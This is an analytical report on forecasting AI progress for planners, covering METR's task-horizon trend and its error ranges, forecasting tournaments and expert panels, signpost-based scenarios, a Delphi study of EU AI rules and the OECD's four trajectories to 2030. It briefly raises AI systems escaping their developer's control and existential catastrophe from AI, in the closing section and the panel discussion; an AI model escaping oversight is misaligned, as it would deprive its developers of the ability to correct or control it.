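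Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data then available and comparing the result with what followed. They started with cost records for 66 technologies, kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement and used six years of data for each forecast. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew much as the formula predicts as the forecasts looked further ahead, but they were larger than it implies because unusually good or bad years tend to come in runs. The version that treats each year's shock as independent understated the squared error by about half. The model fitted well once they allowed for the correlation between years. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias, but over longer periods progress was slightly slower than forecast.

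This strongly supports extending trends in costs, and it fits the earlier finding that models beat experts on the costs of energy technologies. The sharp breaks in the records were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. But Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their full records. They left out nuclear electricity, for example, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would keep improving, so the real risk was higher than the test suggests.

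The task horizon is also growing faster than any of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data improved. Doubling every seven months is a logarithmic rate of about 1.19 a year, compared with 0.84 for the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster also do so more erratically, and DNA sequencing had a K of 0.83. If the task horizon is equally erratic and a planner extrapolates from six yearly changes, the typical error is a factor of about four after two years and more than 70 after ten.

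For the seven-month trend, the ten-year error is about six doublings in either direction, which gives a range from 16 to about 85,000 work-years. Roughly one outcome in three would fall outside that range. The two-year range, from about one week to four months of work, is narrow enough to be useful for planning. The formula assumes that the average rate stays the same, so these ranges do not cover a lasting change in that rate, such as one caused by AI taking over its own development.

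METR can't narrow the range much by testing more models each year. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the estimated rate depends only on the first and last values in the record, so the estimate improves only as the record gets longer. They also found that forecasts improved with more years of data, up to the longest span they could test. That favours the seven-month estimate over the 89-day one, unless the process behind AI progress has changed. The METR investigation of Anthropic is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

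### Benchmarks and real work

Critics object that the chart describes performance on tests rather than on real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human timings come from a very small and biased sample. The original paper lists ways its tasks differ from ordinary work: programs can score them all, none involves interacting with other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. *The latest AI scaling graph* praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects human time as a measure of their difficulty. It also accuses METR of dropping the original paper's qualifications on its blog.

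That last charge is too strong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post in question, said that the models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill office work on a computer and that the trend's connection to real-world impact was unclear. It also reports that how long a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. This is a fair answer to the complaint about difficulty, though the mixed results for GPT-5 limit it.

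METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less robust data. It found similar exponential growth in time horizons of very different lengths, so the growth rate may carry over to other fields even where the number of hours does not. But METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

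AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research, and these figures test the objection more directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, AI agents' estimated success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. These results put OpenAI's 50 per cent horizon at two or three hours in October, far below the 16 hours or more that METR's tests had given the best models in the spring.

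The difference between time horizons inferred from benchmarks and those at AI companies is larger at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while someone who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, the benchmark horizons would be only three or four times as long.

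Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If AI's performance on real work improved at the benchmark's rate, it would reach today's benchmark figure in about three years at a seven-month doubling time, or in 20 months at four. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether performance on real work is improving that fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that it isn't, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

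OpenAI's own figures look better at lower success rates. In October its agents completed a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At that success rate, task length had more than doubled in seven months, at least matching METR's long-run trend. OpenAI made the estimates itself, and its researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over. Still, both findings can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks but still failing at some easy ones. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon was four hours, about a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. At OpenAI the ratio seems to be closer to a tenth.

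The success rate a planner should extend depends on the decision. An agency worried about AI-assisted discoveries or cyberattacks can reasonably use the 50 per cent horizon, or one for a lower success rate, because someone can run an AI many times and keep the attempt that works. An electricity company thinking of letting AI operate its switches needs a success rate closer to 99 per cent. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. If Claude Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon is taken as 16 hours, extending its fitted curve gives a 99 per cent horizon of about ten minutes.

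## Forecasting panels: putting probabilities on events without precedent

Planners can extend the trend in METR's measurements, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. Any probability they put on such an event has to rely on people's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has collected such judgements in two large exercises, and some of the answers can now be checked.

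### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, disease, nuclear war and climate change. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions that resolve within a year or two. The rest were specialists, mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to estimate the danger of biological catastrophes, describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists. Members of the combined groups debated again and submitted new individual forecasts.

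Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, it offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median specialist saw a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9 and 1 per cent. For catastrophes caused by AI, a secondary account, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reports estimates of about 12 per cent from AI specialists and about 2 per cent from superforecasters.

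In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. But readers of the announcement pointed out that the specialists' estimate of the chance of nuclear extinction, 0.55 per cent, was about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent.

Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had been sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that replies often took more than a week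 and that a team consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

The specialists are not representative of their professions. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Just over half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

The wording of a question can also change forecasts. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were lower by a factor of about a million. One of its employees thought the effect would be smaller among people used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the difference between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates.

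### How the near-term questions turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
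| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance. An event with that chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so this result alone would not prove the superforecasters wrong. But they gave the four results an average chance of only 9.7 per cent, and the specialists gave them 24.6 per cent. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the low forecasts are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

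Reasoning from past frequencies can produce an error of this kind. If an event has failed to happen on n occasions and a forecaster knows nothing else, a rule from the mathematician Laplace gives its chance of happening at least once in the next k as

k / (n + k + 1)

The 2022 Olympiad was the sixty-third, and no AI had won gold at any of them. With three more contests by the end of 2025, the rule gives 3/67, or about 4.5 per cent, which lies between the two groups' forecasts. The participants may have reasoned differently, but someone who used only this rule would have been just as surprised.

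The rule counts failures but ignores how close each one came to success. A program that cannot read the questions and one that misses gold by a single point both add one to n. Forecasters who have a measure of performance can do better by estimating when it will reach the required level. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give an example from chess. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Until then, a count of past matches would have shown only defeats. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an exception among AI forecasts, though, and suggest that forecasters usually did worse because they were predicting something less clearly defined than a chess rating.

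Participants made the opposite error with green technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups had forecast 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

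Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate and may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. The institute attributes the formulas' success partly to questions about rare events that did not occur and quantities that changed slowly. A government shouldn't conclude that a formula will forecast AI better than people can, because most of these questions involved little change.

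### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a second exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The organisers ask some questions more than once, so they can see whether people change their minds.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence was imminent. Roughly half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median from this panel hides much of both.

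The forecast planners are most likely to see is a date for artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

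The year 2050 is therefore a conditional median. Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039, and the overall chance does not pass 50 per cent until the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions. For a ten-year plan, the 20 per cent chance by 2039 is more useful than the 2050 median. The definition is also so demanding that AI could disrupt many occupations well before meeting it.

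The same survey covered METR's task horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80 per cent horizon it then estimated at 3.1 hours, almost reaching the experts' median forecast more than seven months early.

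Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December is one doubling about every seven months, so the median expert's forecast matched METR's long-run trend rather than the faster recent one. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, which implies that doublings would slow to about one every three years after 2026. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but anyone who adopts their date is assuming that the trend will break. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

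The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. In late 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. The objection weakens this example, but the tournament's benchmark questions and the task-horizon forecast also suggest that experts have been too cautious.

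In 2025 and 2026, the panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average expected rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

Survey answers can easily be mistaken for probabilities, as happened with another question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", so the expected share is not the chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the confusion. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), also complained that even the "slow" scenario described something close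 to general AI and so left sceptics with no option that matched their view.

### What near-term accuracy can tell a ten-year planner

A weather forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of rain on 100 days has a good record if it rains on about 20 of them. A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 can be tested only once, and nobody could score it if humanity died out. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people discussed their disagreements about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. If no such catastrophe happens, an observer who had begun by trusting both groups equally would favour the sceptics by only 56 to 44, because the worried group gave that outcome an 80 per cent chance and the sceptics gave it 99.88 per cent.

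Forecasters can't easily replace that trial with many smaller ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and long-run outcomes lack good proxies. The 2022 results support this, because participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions barely correlated with their estimates of risk by 2100. The superforecasters' record therefore doesn't establish that their low estimates are right, and the specialists' smaller error on AI benchmarks doesn't establish that their higher ones are, since a person can correctly judge how fast AI will advance and still misjudge how dangerous it will be.

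The evidence for superforecasters' skill also comes from much shorter horizons. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, summarised in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ten years is about twelve times as long as 300 days. The tournament will provide a better test in 2030, when its next questions resolve. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists, while specialists gave 9 per cent.

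Until then, near-term results are most useful for spotting errors in forecasts of how fast AI advances. If panels repeatedly underestimate progress, planners have reason to prepare for earlier dates than the panels' medians, although the panels could still be right about a slowdown in the 2030s.

### Scenarios with early signs attached

*A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 Foreign Affairs essay by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposes a way to use short-range forecasting skill in long-range planning. Planners first choose a few scenarios. For each one, they identify early signs that the world is heading toward it and turn those signs into precise questions with deadlines. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each sign and revise their estimates as news comes in. The scenarios may be ten years off, but forecasters can find out within a year or two whether they were right about the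 signs.

The electricity network company could use this method for its plans to 2036. In one scenario, demand from data centres keeps doubling every three years (26 per cent growth a year). In another, AI takes over most of the work of designing its successors, and demand doubles every eighteen months (59 per cent a year). The company chooses growth of more than 50 per cent in the region's demand during 2028 as its sign of acceleration. Suppose its forecasters give this a 70 per cent chance under acceleration and a 10 per cent chance under the old trend, and its planners, considering only these two scenarios, initially put the odds of acceleration at one to four.

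If the sign appears, the odds of acceleration increase sevenfold to seven to four, which raises the chance from 20 to 64 per cent. If it does not appear, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. The company need not wait until the end of 2028 to act. The overall chance of the sign is initially 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10, or 22 per cent. If news about AI research leads forecasters to raise it to 40 per cent by mid-2027, the implied chance of acceleration is 50 per cent, and the company has gained more than a year to order transformers.

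A sign is useful only if its probability differs between scenarios. The company would learn little from rising investment in AI because it would occur in both scenarios. Demand might also jump because one large firm had moved into the region, so the company needs other signs, such as reports from outside evaluators that AI does most of the research at a leading developer.

The calculation also requires conditional forecasts, the 70 and the 10 per cent, and the company can check only the one for the scenario that occurs. Describing acceleration in detail may lead forecasters to overestimate its probability, as Tetlock found with his Canadian scenarios. Forecasters can also badly underestimate how likely a sign is to appear. Superforecasters, for example, thought Olympiad gold by 2025 was very unlikely. A planner who had chosen it as a sign of rapid progress should still have watched for it,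 because an unlikely sign that appears can change the odds a great deal. If none of the chosen signs appears, the world may be heading for a scenario that is not on the list.

The 22-person study comes close to testing this approach, since its participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about AI risk. But they started from a disagreement rather than a set of scenarios.

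Cost used to be another obstacle, because a company might need forecasts of dozens of signs every month. AI systems may now supply them cheaply. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, based on its own benchmark, and in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting competition, for the first time. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts still thought AI systems weaker than superforecasters on conditional questions. A company could sensibly let AI track how likely each sign is and have people judge what the sign would mean.

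### A Delphi study of European AI governance

Some panels advise on what governments should do without estimating probabilities. In a standard Delphi study, experts see the group's answers and revise their own, usually moving towards agreement, whereas a policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements and options. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a policy Delphi in mid-2024 on how European rules for AI could stay useful as the technology changed.

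The researchers invited 203 experts and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second, from 29 people in all. Most were academics, officials or members of think tanks and campaign groups. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and only one answered the second. Participants rated statements on five-point scales for probability, desirability or importance, and explained their reasons. The researchers gave participants only general findings from the first round and let new people join the second, so the study was closer to a pair of linked surveys than to a classic Delphi.

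The experts agreed most about enforcement. Fifteen of 18 rated sufficient resources for the authorities as important for keeping the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, adaptable to new developments. Updating the law through secondary legislation came next. A definition of AI that favours no particular technology scored lower, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, came last, although EU policy relies on both. One respondent wanted "very competent authorities that can both enforce and advise". For governments, this means that a law written to cover unforeseen systems will have little effect if the authorities lack the staff to apply it.

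Ojanen and colleagues also found that experts often doubted they would get the policies they wanted. Some 86 per cent thought strong global institutions for AI desirable by the end of the decade, but only 28 per cent thought them likely. About 81 per cent expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Many praised citizen participation in their comments, then placed it last when they had to rank priorities.

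With so few respondents, one or two people could shift these percentages noticeably, and including more people from industry might have changed the strong opposition to self-regulation. "Likely" on a five-point scale is also too vague to score, so if global institutions fail to appear by 2030, nobody will be able to say whether the experts' doubts were well calibrated.

Their reasons and the conflicts between their recommendations are still useful for drafting policy. Most of them, for instance, wanted the EU to regulate the computing power behind AI, which would let it act before systems reached the public. But Ojanen and colleagues warn that more efficient models could quickly make such rules obsolete.

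## The OECD's four AI trajectories to 2030

In February 2026, the OECD published four scenarios for AI in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels for probabilities, but Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues give none because they consider the course of AI too uncertain to say how likely each scenario is. The scenarios cover less than five years, about half the length of a ten-year plan, but they vary the same measured trend that such a plan would have to extend.

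*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* draws on a literature review, using evidence available up to October 2025, and on interviews with nine experts in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Eight of the nine worked at universities and the other at the UK's AI Security Institute, so none came from the companies that build the most advanced systems. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the scenarios. The study is a working paper, so it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members, but it contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

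### Four scenarios on a five-point scale

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They can do tasks that take people hours, but they still invent facts and need detailed instructions. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined work that takes people hours or days, while people set the tasks and check important decisions. If progress continues, AI completes many digital jobs that would take a person about a month, and people set only the goals and limits. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work and can revise its plans when circumstances change, though robots still lag behind people in most roles.

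Hobbs and colleagues also scored each scenario on the OECD's nine AI capability indicators, which compare AI with human abilities. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level.

| Indicator | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
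| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means judging one's own reasoning and knowing what one does not know. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical. The starting scores describe the systems of late 2024, so the stall scenario leaves out improvements made during 2025.

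The four scenarios assume that abilities keep improving at their present relative speeds. Each has two variants that relax this assumption. In one variant of the stall, for example, AI gets better at mathematics and programming but cannot string tasks together. In a variant of continued progress, "forgetful" AI creates and reasons well but cannot learn on the job. The researchers call the two variants of the accelerating scenario speculative. One is artificial general intelligence, which scores 5 on every indicator. The other is superintelligence, which exceeds 5 on all but the two physical indicators. The scale stops at 5, so it cannot show how far a superintelligence would surpass people.

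Each scenario also has a historical parallel. The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960, and the discovery of new antibiotics slowed once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips kept doubling in power about every two years for five decades, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and faster. Trends in technology have therefore taken all four shapes, but one chosen example of each cannot show how common it is. Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies is better evidence of that, and it mostly favoured extending the existing trend.

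### What could change the rate

The case for continued progress rests partly on estimates that developers can keep increasing the computing power they use for training until about 2030. The largest training run would then use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's and might draw six gigawatts of electricity, which Hobbs and colleagues compare with the roughly 20 gigawatts that all data centres in the United States were using. They expect power to be among the first limits, and think chips and data could run short at about the same time or later.

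Developers may have to slow the growth in computing power used to train models to reason sooner. They had been increasing it about tenfold a year, while the total computing power available for training grew only about fourfold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would need all of the available computing power by about 2026. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference, since the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

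Acceleration depends more on whether AI speeds up its own development. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26 per cent more tasks. In a different trial, experienced developers working in their own areas of expertise took about 20 per cent longer with AI, though they believed it had helped. These trials used tools from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

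### One trend bent four ways

To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extended METR's task horizon in four ways:

- If progress stalls, the horizon levels off at double its 2025 value.
- If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before.
- If progress continues, the horizon keeps doubling every seven months.
- If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

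Their text gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a starting horizon of 217 minutes, but their table has 137. METR published 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so 217 is probably a misreading of "2" and "17" as one number. The results printed with the scenarios also fit 137. By coincidence, METR re-estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes in January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, so 217 is the better starting point for comparison with later models. The table in this section calculates the scenarios from both starting points over the 58 months from August 2025 to June 2030, with the first doubling taking seven months wherever growth continues.

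| Scenario | From 137 minutes | From 217 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Slows | 62 hours | 98 hours |
| Continues | about 710 hours | about 1,130 hours |
| Accelerates | about 125 work-years | about 200 work-years |

The OECD's figure for continued progress is 24 days. This matches eight doublings from 137 minutes, or about 585 hours, if a day has 24 hours. But METR counts working time, and 585 hours of work would take someone who works 2,000 hours a year three and a half months. The scenario's summary mentions tasks that take a person "roughly a month", so the 24-day figure implies a considerably more capable system than the summary does.

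The same conversion affects the upper limit. Hobbs and colleagues stop their curves at one month because they assume the measure is no longer a useful guide to AI's capabilities beyond that length. This is sensible, given how hard it is to time people on very long tasks. But they set the limit at 43,830 minutes, which is every minute of a calendar month and equals more than four months of working time.

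Starting from 217 minutes, the accelerating curve passes the one-month limit in late 2028 and the steady one in early 2030. Beyond that limit, both are labelled only "more than one month", although by June 2030 the steady curve reaches about seven months of work and the accelerating one 200 years. The claim that AI matches people at most cognitive work in only one of the two scenarios therefore comes from the researchers' judgement, not from the published curves.

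The OECD applied the same rules to six other kinds of task, using METR's estimates. The starting points ranged from 1.8 minutes for using a computer by sight to more than 12 hours for answering scientific questions. Growth rates matter even more, because computer use had an estimated doubling time of four months and, if progress continues, would overtake software engineering and pass the one-month limit by 2030. METR warned that its estimates for individual benchmarks were noisy and that computer use was especially uncertain, so the data can't support a precise ranking for 2030.

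Driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of 20 months. Even in the accelerating scenario, a car would go only about a day without human intervention by 2030.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The accelerating scenario has an odd mathematical property. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, N doublings take

d × (1 − r^N) / (1 − r)

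months. With d = 7 and r = 0.9, the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 6.3 and the third 5.67. As N grows, r^N shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 7/0.1, or 70 months, but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into the time between August 2025 and June 2031. In minutes, the horizon t months after the start is

217 / (1 − t/70)^6.58

where 6.58 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. At 70 months the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite.

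No real quantity can do this, so the rule must fail before June 2031. By mid-2030 each doubling would take about five weeks, and the thirtieth would take ten days. Developers who need months to train and test a model could not keep up that pace. The curve may still describe a few years of acceleration, but planners should not use its last stretch to predict dates.

A smaller speed-up only postpones the problem. If each doubling took 3 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 years. If each doubling instead took 30 per cent longer than the last, the horizon would still grow without limit, but by mid-2030 a doubling would take about two years.

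Hobbs and colleagues call their choice of 10 per cent "relatively arbitrary". They estimate that the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30 per cent quicker than the last, in 2034 if it were 3 per cent quicker, and in 2037 with no acceleration. They don't state what horizon marks its arrival, but assuming about 20 doublings from August 2025 reproduces all their dates.

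| Each doubling quicker by | Time for 20 doublings | Year reached | Limit for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 months | 2027 | 23 months |
| 10% | 61 months | 2030 | 70 months |
| 3% | 106 months | 2034 | 233 months |
| 0% | 140 months | 2037 | none |

Twenty doublings multiply the horizon by about a million, but about eight are enough to reach the one-month limit. If this reading is right, the dates depend on the part of the curve where the researchers themselves think the measure is no longer useful. The ten-year gap between 2027 and 2037 also comes entirely from a percentage that nobody has measured.

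Future data will not settle the percentage quickly. In August 2027, two years from the start, the accelerating curve gives 57 hours, the steady one 39 and the slowing one 23. All three fall within the confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a simple hyperbola, which, like the OECD's accelerating curve, reaches infinity at a fixed date. But the OECD's curve stays close to an exponential in its early years, so that test does not rule it out.

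A coming stall would be just as hard to detect. METR explains that a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

The meaning of "continues" also depends on which past trend the planner extends. The OECD used METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, not the faster recent one. Its accelerating scenario reaches a four-month doubling time only around the beginning of 2028. A planner who assumed a four-month doubling time today and held it constant would get a horizon of about 42 work-years by June 2030, which is much closer to the OECD's accelerating scenario than to its continuing one.

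### The stall level after four months of new models

Hobbs and colleagues published their scenarios on 3 February 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two days later. METR added the model to its chart on 20 February, with an estimate of about 12 hours. That is well above the stall level, whether that level is 4.6 or 7.2 hours, and above the other three curves, which have hardly begun to separate and all give about 6.5 hours for February.

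This comparison is less decisive than it looks. METR had enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January, so only the higher stall level, 7.2 hours, is roughly comparable with the new measurements. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before the OECD paper, has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the enlarged set, above the lower stall level of 4.6 hours but below the higher one. The lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, so that measurement alone does not rule out a stall at 7.2. Claude Mythos Preview scored higher the following month, but at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

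The horizon at an 80 per cent success rate is a more reliable measure here because it depends less on the longest tasks. The OECD paper puts GPT-5's horizon on this measure at 26 minutes, which makes the stall level 52 minutes. If the new tasks raised the stall level as much as they raised GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon, it would be about 80 minutes. The best model stood at 1.5 hours in April 2026, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours in May. By then, AI's software engineering ability had clearly passed the level where the OECD's scenario had it stalling until 2030.

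The result covers one kind of work, on tests that can be scored automatically, and OpenAI's agents did less well on the company's own research tasks. Progress could also still stop at a higher level, so raising the stall scenario's plateau to the best current measurements is better than dropping the scenario because its original plateau was too low.

### What a bent trend leaves out

Bending a trend is a good way to represent a change in its rate, which a single extrapolation hides. The OECD's four scenarios let a government ask what would happen if growth slowed or sped up, whereas Kahn and Wiener's eight variations all kept the same trends. However, each OECD scenario follows a single pattern until 2030, and Hobbs and colleagues accept that AI might instead advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

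New kinds of event are harder to fit into the four trajectories. The OECD paper lists technical limits, lower investment, public caution and government policy among the possible causes of a stall, but all of them would appear under "progress stalls", with the same scores on all nine indicators. The electricity network company would have to prepare for them quite differently. If AI reaches a technical ceiling, businesses may go on adopting the systems they have, and demand for power could keep rising for years. If governments shut down large data centres after an accident, the company could lose its biggest customers within a week.

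The OECD's trajectories cover what AI can do, not what it does or how people use it, so they would not show an AI system escaping its developer's control. The OECD has studied longer-term benefits and risks in separate foresight work. A planner would need to combine the two, for example by asking what effects a serious AI accident in 2028 would have under slow progress and under fast progress.

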